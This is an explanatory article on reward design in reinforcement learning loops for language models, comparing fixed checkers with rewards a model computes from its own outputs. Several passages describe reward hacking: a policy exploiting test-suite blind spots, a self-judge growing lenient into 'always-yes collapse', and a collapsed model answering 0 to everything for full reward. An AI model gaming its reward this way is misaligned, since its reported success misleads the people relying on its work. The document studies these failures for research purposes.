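# Fixed and model-dependent rewards in self-training loops: what keeps training stable

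## What is a self-training loop, and what makes its target fixed?

A self-training loop trains a machine-learning model on its own attempts. The model answers a set of questions, something scores the answers, and the scores are used to update the model before it answers again. An early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by learning from games against itself. Such loops are now a standard late stage in building language models that solve mathematics problems and write code, where they are usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. "Verifiable" means that a program can compute the reward, for example by comparing a final answer with an answer key.

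The scorer can be a program, a person, a second model, or the model being trained. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) argues that this choice determines how much a loop can improve the model. A compiler checks programs as reliably at the end of training as at the start, while a reward based on the model's own confidence cannot take the model beyond what it already knows. This argument rests on a more general claim that a loop stays stable because its scoring stays fixed. Testing that claim requires precise definitions of "fixed" and "stable".

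### One round of the loop

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) reduce the many published methods to four steps: sample questions, have the model generate answers, have an external source label the answers good or bad, and fine-tune the model on the labeled answers.

Suppose a language model answers the question 17 × 24 eight times. Its attempts differ because it draws each word at random from a probability distribution. Three end in 408, which is right, four in 398 and one in 418. A checker, which is a program that accepts or rejects answers by set rules, gives 1 to each 408 and 0 to the rest, so the average score is 0.375. The training procedure subtracts this average from every score, which leaves +0.625 for each right answer and −0.375 for each wrong one. It then adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive number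 become more probable and answers with a negative number less probable. When the same question comes up again, the model may get it right five times out of eight. Training on code works the same way, except that the checker runs each program against a set of tests.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first training run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers to each question.

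If the eight answers are all right or all wrong, the subtraction leaves only zeros and the model learns nothing from that question. The loop therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds some of the time. Davis and Recht point out that no refinement of the algorithm removes this requirement.

### Policy, reward and baseline

The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a given question. The usual notation is π_θ(y | x), the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to question x. The reward R(x, y) is the number that an answer earns, and the target is the rule that assigns those numbers. Training tries to raise the expected reward, the average over questions and over the model's own answers:

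J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x).

When rewards are 0 or 1 and there is one question, J is the probability that the checker accepts the model's answer. The 3/8 in the example estimates this probability from eight samples.

As long as R does not itself depend on θ, the direction in which J rises fastest is

∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)].

Each sampled answer moves the weights towards making that answer more likely, by an amount proportional to its reward. The procedure subtracts the group average as a baseline, b, so R − b replaces R in the formula.

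The baseline changes as the model learns. Once seven answers in eight are right, the average is 0.875, so a right answer counts for only +0.125 and a wrong one for −0.875. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes the group average as a "dynamic baseline" that reflects the difficulty of the problem. The target stays fixed because the baseline adds nothing to the expected update. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π_θ over the model's answers is exactly zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by the baseline b. The baseline does reduce the random variation between batches of samples.

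The proof requires that b not depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from. A group average slightly violates this condition because it includes that answer's own reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the violation is harmless. An average over only the other answers satisfies the condition, and using the full group average instead just multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G for a group of G answers. With eight answers that factor is 7/8, equivalent to a slightly smaller step. Experiments also support this. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports comparable accuracy after replacing the group average with a constant 0 or 1.

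Two common refinements do more than a baseline does. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Davis and Recht calculate that an idealised GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the chance of a correct answer. This quantity rises whenever p rises, so the division changes how much weight each question gets but not which answers count as correct. Many systems also generate answers with one piece of software, train with another, and correct for the mismatch with capped weights. Han and Hu find that, with this capping, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update. This biases the estimated direction of improvement, but the rule for scoring answers stays the same, so the answer 408 still earns 1.

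### Targets that stay put and targets that follow the model

A target is fixed if the same answer gets the same reward throughout training, and model-dependent if that reward changes as the model changes.

The result of a game is the oldest example of a fixed target. In chess, the rules determine who won a finished game, regardless of who played it (the opponent's changing strength is a separate complication). *GameSmith* (2026) extends the idea to language models with a system that generates new two-player games inside templates whose reward code is fixed. A test suite is another example. DeepSeek scored competition programs by running them against predefined test cases. Proof checkers are the strictest of the three. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system in which the model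 tries to prove or disprove statements in Lean, a language in which software can verify every logical step. The model loses one point for each step, which favours short proofs, and an attempt succeeds only if Lean accepts it.

Majority vote is the clearest example of a target that changes with the model. The majority-vote reward gives 1 to the most common answer among the model's own samples and 0 to the others. In the example above, that answer is 398, so each 398 earns 1 and each 408 earns 0. If the model later comes to favour 408, each 408 will earn 1 instead, even though the correct answer hasn't changed. Subtracting a baseline could not cause this reversal, because subtracting the same number from every score keeps them in the same order. *TTRL* (2025) uses this method, sampling 64 answers to a question for the vote and training on 32 of them.

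*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards the model for self-certainty, a measure of how confident it is in the words of its own answer. At each word, the formula measures the distance between the model's distribution over possible next words and a uniform distribution, in which every word is equally likely. The reward is the average of these distances over the answer. Updating the weights changes the model's distributions, so the same text then gets a different score. Applying the same formula to a stored copy of the starting model would give a fixed target.

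The model can also act as judge. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) turn each instruction into a checklist and have the model in training decide whether its own answers satisfy each item. They point out that, because the judge shares the model's weights, the measured reward can rise because the answers improve or because the judge becomes more lenient, and nothing in the update favors one over the other. A live judge is one that shares the current weights of the model in training or works from its current answers.

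User ratings are harder to classify. People who talk to a chatbot every day may come to trust it more, or adopt its opinions, and then rate an answer higher than they once would have. The target then depends on the model through its influence on users, even though they share no weights with it. If the model never affected the raters, their ratings would not make the target model-dependent, even if they were inconsistent.

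### Fixed, external and correct

Discussions of verifiable rewards often conflate three properties of a target, though a target can have any one of them without the others. A target is fixed if it does not change during training. It is external if something other than the model in training computes it, such as a program, a proof checker or a person. It is correct if it matches the task its designers intended.

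| Target | Fixed? | External? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proof checker | Yes | Yes | Yes for the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem |
| Frozen reward model | Yes | Yes, if separate from the model in training | Only in part; its mistakes are fixed too |
| Test suite that engineers revise | Only between revisions | Yes | Often more so after a revision |
| Live self-judge | No | No | Perhaps at first, with nothing to keep it so |

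AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements that a language model had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. Hubert and colleagues note that a mistranslated statement is still useful for training because it can still be proved or disproved. But a proof of that statement does not solve the original problem, even if the proof checker accepts it.

A reward model is trained to predict which answers people, or other models, would prefer. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. Once its weights stop changing, a reward model is a frozen judge, which always gives the same answer the same score. DeepSeek still avoided using reward models for reasoning tasks, arguing in *DeepSeek-R1* that they are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better.

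A fixed test suite can still reward wrong programs. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite work in which an 80-fold expansion of the tests for a standard set of programming problems lowered measured success by up to 28.9%, because the old tests had let wrong programs through. Engineers who add the missing tests halfway through a training run make the target less fixed but more correct. If they do so because the model has found a loophole, the target has changed in response to the model, but through a human decision about the task rather than as a side effect of updating the model.

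### A target that moves and a target that is wrong about new answers

A moving target and a fixed but faulty one can look the same, because in both cases the reward goes up while the quality of the work goes down. Suppose the test suite for a sorting program contains no list with repeated numbers. Early in training, the model's faulty programs crash and fail the tests. Later, the model writes a program that sorts correctly but deletes duplicates, and it passes. The tests are the same as before, but the policy has reached a kind of error that they could never detect.

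*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes this situation formally. For each question, the checker accepts a set of answers made up of correct answers and wrong ones, called accepted errors. With a fixed checker and a fixed task, both groups stay the same throughout training, and only the probability the policy assigns to each group changes. The expected reward is the sum of the two probabilities, p_correct + p_error, so it can rise while p_correct falls.

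Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, make the same distinction for models that both produce and interpret images. A policy can exploit the blind spots of a frozen judge, and if the two share weights, training can also change the judge. Their test for such a change applies to any loop. They set aside pairs of good and bad outputs before training and had the judge score them again at every checkpoint. The frozen judge's rankings stayed the same, as they must, while the shared judge got worse at telling good from bad. If the scores on the saved pairs hold steady while the judge increasingly disagrees with independent measures of new outputs, training has changed the outputs but not the target.

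Gupta and Joshi describe checker error as "non-stationary", meaning that it changes as the policy improves. When the checker is a program whose rules never change, its error can change only because the mix of answers reaching it has changed. For checkers that compare answers with a reference, they offer non-stationary error as a hypothesis that still needs direct measurement.

### What "stable" means

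Engineers often call a run stable when the optimisation does not break down numerically, with no sudden, extreme growth in the size of the updates. Such breakdowns can have little to do with the target. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same word, even with identical weights. One correction multiplies the ratios of those probabilities over the whole answer, but Han and Hu warn that the product can span several orders of magnitude when answers are long. A discrepancy of 0.1% per word, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000 words, even if the checker is perfect.

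In learning theory, "stable" more often means that the model settles. A stable point is a model that doesn't change when it is retrained on the data or rewards that result from it. Loops with model-dependent targets can have stable points, including bad ones. He and colleagues prove that a majority-vote loop converges on always giving the answer that was most common at the start, provided that this answer stays the most common and each update makes it more probable. The model in the arithmetic example would settle on 398.

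The argument for fixed targets is mainly about another sense of stability, in which the measured reward keeps tracking true performance during training. Fixed targets are meant to prevent collapse, a large loss of true performance that often occurs while the measured reward rises or holds steady. The loop's own reward curve cannot be used to detect such a failure, so an experiment that looks for it needs a second measure outside the loop, such as accuracy on problems with known answers.

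## Why does a fixed reward give the loop a steady objective?

The idea behind fixed targets is that training can build on its own progress only if "better" keeps the same meaning. When an answer always earns the same reward, later updates don't work against earlier ones. The full argument has four premises:

1. The reward R(x, y) for each question and answer does not depend on the model's weights θ.
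2. The questions, and how often each one comes up, stay the same throughout training. In a game, so does the opponent.
3. Each update follows the gradient of the expected reward closely enough, and in small enough steps, to raise it.
4. When the expected reward rises, performance on the intended task rises too.

**Conclusion:** the expected reward and true performance both rise until they level off, so the loop does not collapse.

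With fixed rewards and fixed questions, J(θ) = E[R(x, y)] is the same function throughout the run, so a given set of weights has the same J at step 100 as at step 10,000. Under the gradient premise, J then does not fall. This doesn't show that the rewarded answers are good, so the argument also needs a reward that tracks the task.

### Why the expected reward cannot fall

Suppose that training is a continuous motion, with the weights always moving in the direction in which J rises fastest: dθ/dt = ∇J(θ). By the chain rule, J then changes at the rate

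dJ/dt = ∇J(θ) · dθ/dt = ‖∇J(θ)‖².

A squared length is never negative, so J never falls. Moya and colleagues begin their analysis of faulty checkers with this result and stress that it applies only to the probability that an output is accepted, not the probability that it is correct.

If rewards are 0 or 1, J cannot exceed 1, so it must eventually level off, though possibly well short of 1. The model also cannot cycle, because returning to earlier weights would mean returning to a lower J. In the 17 × 24 example, suppose that a single adjustable number z sets the chance p of a right answer, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient is p(1 − p), so p rises at the rate p²(1 − p)². At p = 3/8 that is about 0.055. At p = 0.01 or p = 0.99 it is about 560 times smaller. Progress is therefore slow when right answers are very rare or very common, and a model that never gets the answer right does not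 improve.

The same calculation shows what goes wrong when the reward depends on the weights. Suppose each update treats the current rewards as constants, as majority-vote training does. If g is the gradient computed that way, the measured reward changes at the rate

dJ/dt = ‖g‖² + E[dR/dt].

The extra term is the average change in the score of answers the model already gives. It is positive if a judge is becoming more lenient and negative if the judge is becoming stricter. A judge that is becoming stricter can make the measured reward fall while the answers improve. With a fixed reward, the term is zero.

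### Finite steps and sampling noise

Real training moves in jumps, and it estimates the gradient from a limited number of answers. Let η be the size of the step, σ² the variance of the gradient estimate, and L a limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If the estimate is right on average, a standard bound says that the expected value of J after one step is at least

J(θ) + η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇J(θ)‖² − Lη²σ²/2.

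The middle term is the progress from following the gradient. It is positive as long as η is below 2/L; a larger step can overshoot. The last term is the progress lost to noise. Early in training, the gradient is usually large enough for progress to outweigh noise. Near a plateau, the gradient shrinks but the noise remains, so J fluctuates. Smaller steps or larger batches reduce the fluctuation. The guarantee is therefore weaker than in the continuous case. J rises on average until it nears a plateau, but any single step may lower it.

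A brief dip in the reward curve is weak evidence that the model has gotten worse, because each batch's average reward is noisy. DeepSeek's batches held 512 answers. If a model's true acceptance rate were 50% and its answers were independent, the average of such a batch would typically be off by about 2 percentage points. The real error is larger because the 16 answers to one question tend to succeed or fail together.

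### Expert iteration

In each round of expert iteration, the model answers questions, a checker filters the answers, and the model trains to imitate those that pass. Researchers trained theorem provers this way before AlphaProof. One such prover, GPT-F, solved 36.6% of a standard set of high-school competition problems, according to the comparison by Hubert and colleagues.

A round is exact if it uses enough samples to represent all the accepted answers in their true proportions, and if the fine-tuned model fits those answers at least as well as the old one did. An exact round cannot lower the acceptance rate. To see why, let θ be the old weights and θ′ the new ones. The ratio J(θ′)/J(θ) equals the average, over the old model's accepted answers, of π_θ′(y | x)/π_θ(y | x). The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

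log J(θ′) ≥ log J(θ) + E_accepted[log π_θ′(y | x) − log π_θ(y | x)].

The last term is the improvement in fit, which fine-tuning tries to maximise. It is zero if the weights don't change, so the best fit makes it zero or more. Unlike the argument from gradients, this one doesn't require small steps, but it does require good samples, because a model that trains on a handful of accepted answers may memorise them and get worse at everything else.

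A formula from He and colleagues gives the gain in a related case where a penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving far from its previous version. The best possible update multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an acceptance rate of 3/8 rises to 0.62 after one round, 0.82 after two and 0.92 after three. As β approaches zero, the model keeps only accepted answers and its acceptance rate reaches 1 in one round, as in the ideal form of expert iteration.

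He and colleagues derived the formula for majority vote, holding the winning answer constant within each round. The same algebra applies to a checker. But to show that the effects of successive rounds add up, they had to assume that the winning answer never changes. A fixed checker doesn't need this assumption because it accepts the same answers in every round.

### Where the argument came from

Early work on these loops attributed stable training to search rather than to fixed rewards. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned Go starting from random play, and the rules decided who had won each finished game. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described the program as becoming its own teacher. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, reported smooth progress without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier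 research had suggested. They credited the program's search through possible continuations before each move.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the winner of each game, which came from the rules, and the moves that the search preferred, which depended on the latest network. The second target could change without doing harm because the search usually chose better moves than the network alone. After the longer of two training runs, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for its network without search. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a loop can be stable when only part of its training signal is fixed.

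The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based rewards wherever possible because they resist "manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* also warned about reward hacking and added that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process. The two concerns are connected because a frozen reward model gives the policy time to find its weaknesses, and retraining the model to fix them changes the target. DeepSeek expected a rule-based checker to avoid both problems.

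Silver and Sutton (2025) argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a model cannot discover strategies that human experts undervalue if those experts judge its proposed actions before anyone sees the results. They preferred "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences in the world, such as exam results for a language tutor or heart rate for a fitness assistant. Grounded rewards need not be fixed. They proposed a neural network that would choose and combine such signals to suit each user, and would itself change in response to user feedback.

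The explicit contrast between fixed and moving rewards comes from He and colleagues. They claim that outside checkers stay reliable as the model improves. This is true by design for a sound proof checker but less certain for a test suite, as the sorting example shows.

### Long runs with fixed checkers

If the argument is right, performance in long runs with fixed checkers should rise and then level off. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested how predictable that rise is. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour). Software compared each final answer with the known one and gave +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems.

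The share of these held-out attempts that succeeded followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computing power:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ the starting success rate, A the level at which the curve flattens, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B the steepness of the curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The fitted values were 0.645 for A, about 10,900 GPU-hours for C_mid, and 1.70 for B. By this curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Results on a separate mathematics competition also improved, so the gain was not limited to problems like those in training.

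AlphaProof's main training run used about 80,000 TPU-days of computing, meaning the work one of Google's AI chips would do in 80,000 days. During the run, the share of training problems it had proved or disproved rose steadily, as did its success on three sets of problems it had not trained on. It also needed less search to find a proof. By the end, it could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulated steps of search, a rate earlier versions could not match even with far more steps.

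| Run | Source of the reward | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Rules of Go | 40 days, 29 million games | Beat the strongest earlier version 89–11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Answer keys, test cases and format rules | 10,400 steps | Rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | Answer-checking software | 7,400 steps, 100,000 GPU-hours | Levelled off near 64.5% on held-out problems |
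| Khatri and colleagues, larger model | Answer-checking software | 7,100 steps, about 50,000 GPU-hours | Fitted curve flattens at 71% |
| AlphaProof, main run | Lean proof checker | About 80,000 TPU-days | Success on unseen problems rose throughout |

These runs show that a loop with a fixed checker can improve for thousands of steps without collapsing. They are weaker evidence that the fixed checker was the reason, because none had a control run that differed only in using a reward that changed with the model, and because developers are more likely to publish a long run that worked than one that failed.

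### The premises in practice

The successful runs did not meet all four premises, which helps to show how much each one matters.

Even with a fixed reward, the objective J changes if the set of training problems changes. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed a problem once the model had solved it in at least 90% of attempts. Removing easy problems lowers the average reward in training even if no answer gets worse. If nine problems have a success rate of 50% and a tenth has 95%, the average is 54.5%, and it drops to 50% when the tenth problem is removed. Although J changed during the run, the rule raised the level at which success on the held-out problems flattened out. AlphaProof's training also varied how much computing power each problem received. Silver and Sutton argued that a learner will soon outgrow any static procedure for generating training data.

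AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. A style of play that beat one version of the network could lose to the next. Its win rate in training therefore did not measure its progress, and DeepMind rated successive versions by having different players compete.

The case for a fixed reward assumes that the reward tracks the goal. DeepSeek used rewards from its preference models for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's last training stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The assumption also fails when the reward accepts errors. A milder gap between reward and goal appeared in Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, where success on held-out problems of the training type kept rising after progress on other benchmarks had stalled.

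Training with a fixed reward can still become unstable if the optimiser doesn't follow the gradient. DeepSeek's algorithm subtracts a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps. The quantity it maximised therefore changed about 25 times during the R1-Zero run, although the reward for each answer did not. Khatri and colleagues provide a stronger test, because they kept the rewards fixed by using the same checker with several training algorithms. A version of DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers ran past the length limit. Several runs with another algorithm, GSPO, suddenly lost performance partway through, and restarting from an earlier copy rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not the larger one.

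## What happens when the model's own judgment is the reward?

When a model scores its own work, both its answers and its scores depend on its weights. For a single question, the expected reward is then a sum over all possible answers:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) R_θ(y).

The product rule splits the gradient into two terms:

∇J(θ) = Σ R_θ(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) ∇R_θ(y).

The first term makes high-scoring answers more likely, while the second raises the scores of answers the model already gives, which makes the judge more lenient. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time, and as a judge it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The expected reward is 0.54. It rises to 0.60 if the model starts answering correctly 50% of the time, or if the answers stay the same and the judge starts accepting 40% of wrong ones.

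The second term can be useful when there is a known answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, use both terms to train models that grade text on a numerical scale. The model writes out its reasoning, predicts a score, and gets a higher reward the closer the prediction is to a reference score. The reward depends on the weights because the prediction does, but the second term pulls the prediction towards the reference score, which is fixed. Rewards based on a model's own confidence, however, are not "anchored" to a target answer, an outcome in the environment or a human-grounded evaluator (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026). Dash and colleagues warn that a model grading its own answers can undergo an "always-yes collapse", in which it comes to approve everything.

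### Why ignoring the second term doesn't keep the judge still

Many self-training systems use only the first term, treating the scores as constants within each update, although the updated model produces the next round's scores. In the image models that Chen and Pan studied, no gradient pushes the judge to approve more, but the judge still changes because it shares weights with the generator. Chen and Pan distinguish score drift, which any update to shared weights can cause and which may be harmless, from a loss of the ability to rank good outputs above bad ones.

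For some rewards, we can work out exactly what dropping the second term does. If the reward is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer (R = π), the two terms are identical, so dropping one only halves the gradient. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, the second term is the average of ∇ log π over the model's answers, which is zero. If the reward is based on a majority vote over many samples, a small change in the weights usually leaves the majority answer the same, so the second term is zero except at the point where that answer changes. In all three cases, the first term alone shifts probability toward the answers the model already gives most often.

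With many samples, the expected majority-vote reward is the probability of the model's most common answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability p, the expected reward is the larger of p and 1 − p. Although the reward depends on the model, this objective is a fixed function of p, lowest at p = 1/2 and rising to 1 at p = 0 and p = 1. Training can increase it as steadily as training with a checker increases p, but if p starts below 1/2, the model ends up always wrong.

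### A two-answer example

Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, and a model starts out right 40% of the time, which is odds of 2 to 3. If a checker rewards the right answer, the odds of being right rise to 4 to 3, then 8 to 3, then 16 to 3. A majority vote rewards the wrong answer instead, so the odds of being right fall to 1 to 3, then 1 to 6, then 1 to 12. If the model starts out right 60% of the time, the checker and the vote both reward the right answer.

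| Round | Checker, starting at 40% right | Majority vote, starting at 40% right | Either reward, starting at 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 86% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 92% |

The majority-vote reward is measured as the share of samples that agree with the majority. It rises from 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92% from either starting point, so we cannot tell from the reward curve whether the model is learning or reinforcing a mistake.

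Over many questions, average accuracy approaches the share of questions whose starting majority was right. If 80% of the questions start at 60% accuracy and the rest at 40%, the average climbs from 56% to 65%, 71% and 75%, and approaches 80%. If only 20% of the questions start at 60%, it falls from 44% towards 20%. Majority voting often beats a single attempt, so teaching the model to give its majority answer every time can produce real early gains.

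The example assumes that the vote always picks the answer the model is most likely to give, but a vote among a few samples can miss it. With eight samples and ties broken at random, a right answer that the model gives 40% of the time wins the vote about 29% of the time. With 64 samples, it wins about 5% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general bound for the two-answer case. If the model is right with probability ρ, a vote among m samples misses the model's more likely answer with probability at most exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²). The bound is the same for ρ = 0.4 as for ρ = 0.6, so taking more samples makes the vote settle on the model's more likely answer just as reliably when that answer is wrong.

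As a wrong answer becomes more common, the right one also appears in fewer samples. When only 8% of samples are right, more than half of all groups of eight contain no right answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this kind of failure, in which training reinforces a wrong consensus.

### Convergence to the first majority answer

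He et al. prove that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1 in a majority-vote loop, as the example suggests. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the same answer wins every vote (majority stability) and that every update makes it more probable (effective learning). The model may still reach that answer by different lines of reasoning, in the same proportions as before training.

The proof tracks the shortfall ε, the probability of giving any other answer. Let α = e^(1/β) be the factor by which the best possible update would multiply the odds of the majority answer, and let η be the fraction of that improvement that the actual update achieves. Each round multiplies ε by

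1 − η(α − 1)(1 − ε) / (α − (α − 1)ε).

This factor is always between 0 and 1, so the shortfall keeps shrinking. Proving that it shrinks to zero requires slightly strengthening the second assumption so that η never falls below some fixed positive value. Near the end, the factor is about 1 − η(1 − 1/α). If every update is the best possible one, this equals e^(−1/β), the convergence rate in the theorem. In the two-answer example it is 1/2, and the probability of the right answer falls from 8% to 4% to 2%. If each update achieves only a tenth of the possible improvement, the shortfall takes about 14 rounds to halve.

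Majority stability is the more doubtful assumption. He et al. tested it by training on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the vote rose from 7–15% to more than 98% in 50 steps. This was an easy test, because ordinary runs use far fewer samples and train on many questions at once.

When two answers start out almost equally likely, the runner-up can win. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, treat the start of training as a race between the two leading answers. In one simulated case with eight samples per vote, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. They show that the runner-up wins if random noise in the early votes outweighs the initial gap, and that this noise grows with the square root of the step size. Smaller steps therefore favour the initial leader. Shared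 weights can also affect the outcome, because an update that makes a third answer less likely may do the same to one of the two leading answers.

One answer wins out early in training. Hwang and colleagues count a question as decided when one answer reaches 95%. In their 300-step experiments, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer. The theorem is therefore better read as a claim about the early winner, which is usually but not always the initial majority answer. Under either reading, the correct answer has no advantage beyond its initial popularity.

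### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. compared majority-vote rewards with ground-truth rewards by training the same model, Alibaba's small language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the same questions from DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on problems from three mathematics competitions, with 32 attempts at each problem.

At first, majority-vote training matched or beat ground-truth training on all three tests. The results then diverged as test accuracy under majority-vote training fell, even though the majority-vote reward kept rising. The share of training answers for which the vote gave the correct reward also fell.

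This comparison includes the control run that the long runs with fixed checkers lacked, but it doesn't establish the cause. Unlike an answer key, a majority vote changes with the model and is often wrong, and either difference could be responsible. Separating them requires a frozen judge that makes similar mistakes.

He and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse by adjusting the training settings, including the number of samples per vote. With 32 samples, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. If noisy votes had caused the collapse, more samples should have delayed it. He and colleagues suggest that larger votes instead strengthen the majority's signal and speed up convergence.

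A penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. He et al. argue that such penalties suit fixed rewards but can't stabilise rewards that change with the model. The size of each update mattered more. When they split each batch of 64 into 64 separate updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps. They attribute this to rewards going out of date as the model changes between votes.

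He et al. took one majority vote on each of 1,024 questions, then made 1,024 updates with those results held constant. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on all three tests dropped to zero. Because the rewards were fixed, a moving target cannot be the whole cause of the collapse. But the answers were also fixed, so the policy was soon training on text that an older version of itself had written.

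Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. He et al. conclude that tuning can delay the collapse but not prevent it. Their evidence is strongest for small models trained on mathematics.

### Five rewards and how they fail

The same team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards derived from the model itself, tuning the settings separately for each.

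| Reward | What earns a high score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Self-certainty | Next-word distributions far from uniform | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Answers became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per word | Text became repetitive |
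| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next word | Text became repetitive |

The failures result from how the scores are calculated. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so each extra word can only lower it. Averaging over the words removes this advantage for short answers, but it lets the model raise its score by adding predictable words, such as repeated text. Majority vote depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't encourage short or repetitive text.

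*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports a worse result for self-certainty: training collapsed in every setting, across several Qwen models and Meta's Llama models, on mathematics and science questions. Even a Qwen model with extra mathematical training collapsed after about 200 steps. In He and colleagues' experiments, self-certainty was one of the two slowest rewards to fail, and adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented its collapse but brought little improvement. The two studies used different models, data and settings, and neither shows which of these explains the different results.

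### How collapse spreads between questions

The theorem describes what happens when a model trains repeatedly on the same question, so it doesn't explain the faster collapses. With 64 questions per step, one pass through DAPO-17k takes about 266 steps, so the runs that collapsed within 180 or 220 steps had not seen any question twice. The damage must have spread from one question to another through the model's shared weights.

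The way the models failed also points to this. If a model only locked in its initial majority answers, the vote would keep giving correct rewards for questions where the majority started out right. But the share of correct rewards fell to nearly zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the models had lost correct majorities as well as reinforced wrong ones.

In the weak-supervision study, for example, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions with majority vote as the reward. It improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving the final answer 0 to unrelated questions. On a question about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, its reasoning reached the correct amount, 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. On another about the maximum speed of a wheel, it worked out the right formula and again answered 0. Because all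 the samples gave the same answer, they all earned the full reward.

A fixed answer key prevents this strategy from working, even if many of its answers are wrong. A model that answers 0 to everything would earn almost nothing from such a key, but it earns the maximum from a live vote. In another experiment, the same study replaced some correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer and then kept the labels fixed. Qwen models trained on mathematics and science still improved with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse results once half were wrong.

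### Why small training sets were safer

Whether the model collapsed depended on the number of training questions. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority vote on sets of 32 to 16,384 questions, always for 600 steps with 32 questions per step. The model collapsed with 512 or more questions but not with 32 or 128. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 questions using three random seeds and found the same pattern.

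Repeated training on the same question does not seem to explain the collapse. The model trained on each question 600 times in the smallest set, which had 32 questions, and about once in the largest, so repetition should have made the smallest set the most dangerous. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers through small, local changes, while a large set forces a broader change in behaviour. As evidence, they measured how far each model moved from its starting distribution, which was 0.057 for 32 questions and about twice that for 512. This fits their explanation, but a twofold difference is modest compared with the difference in outcomes.

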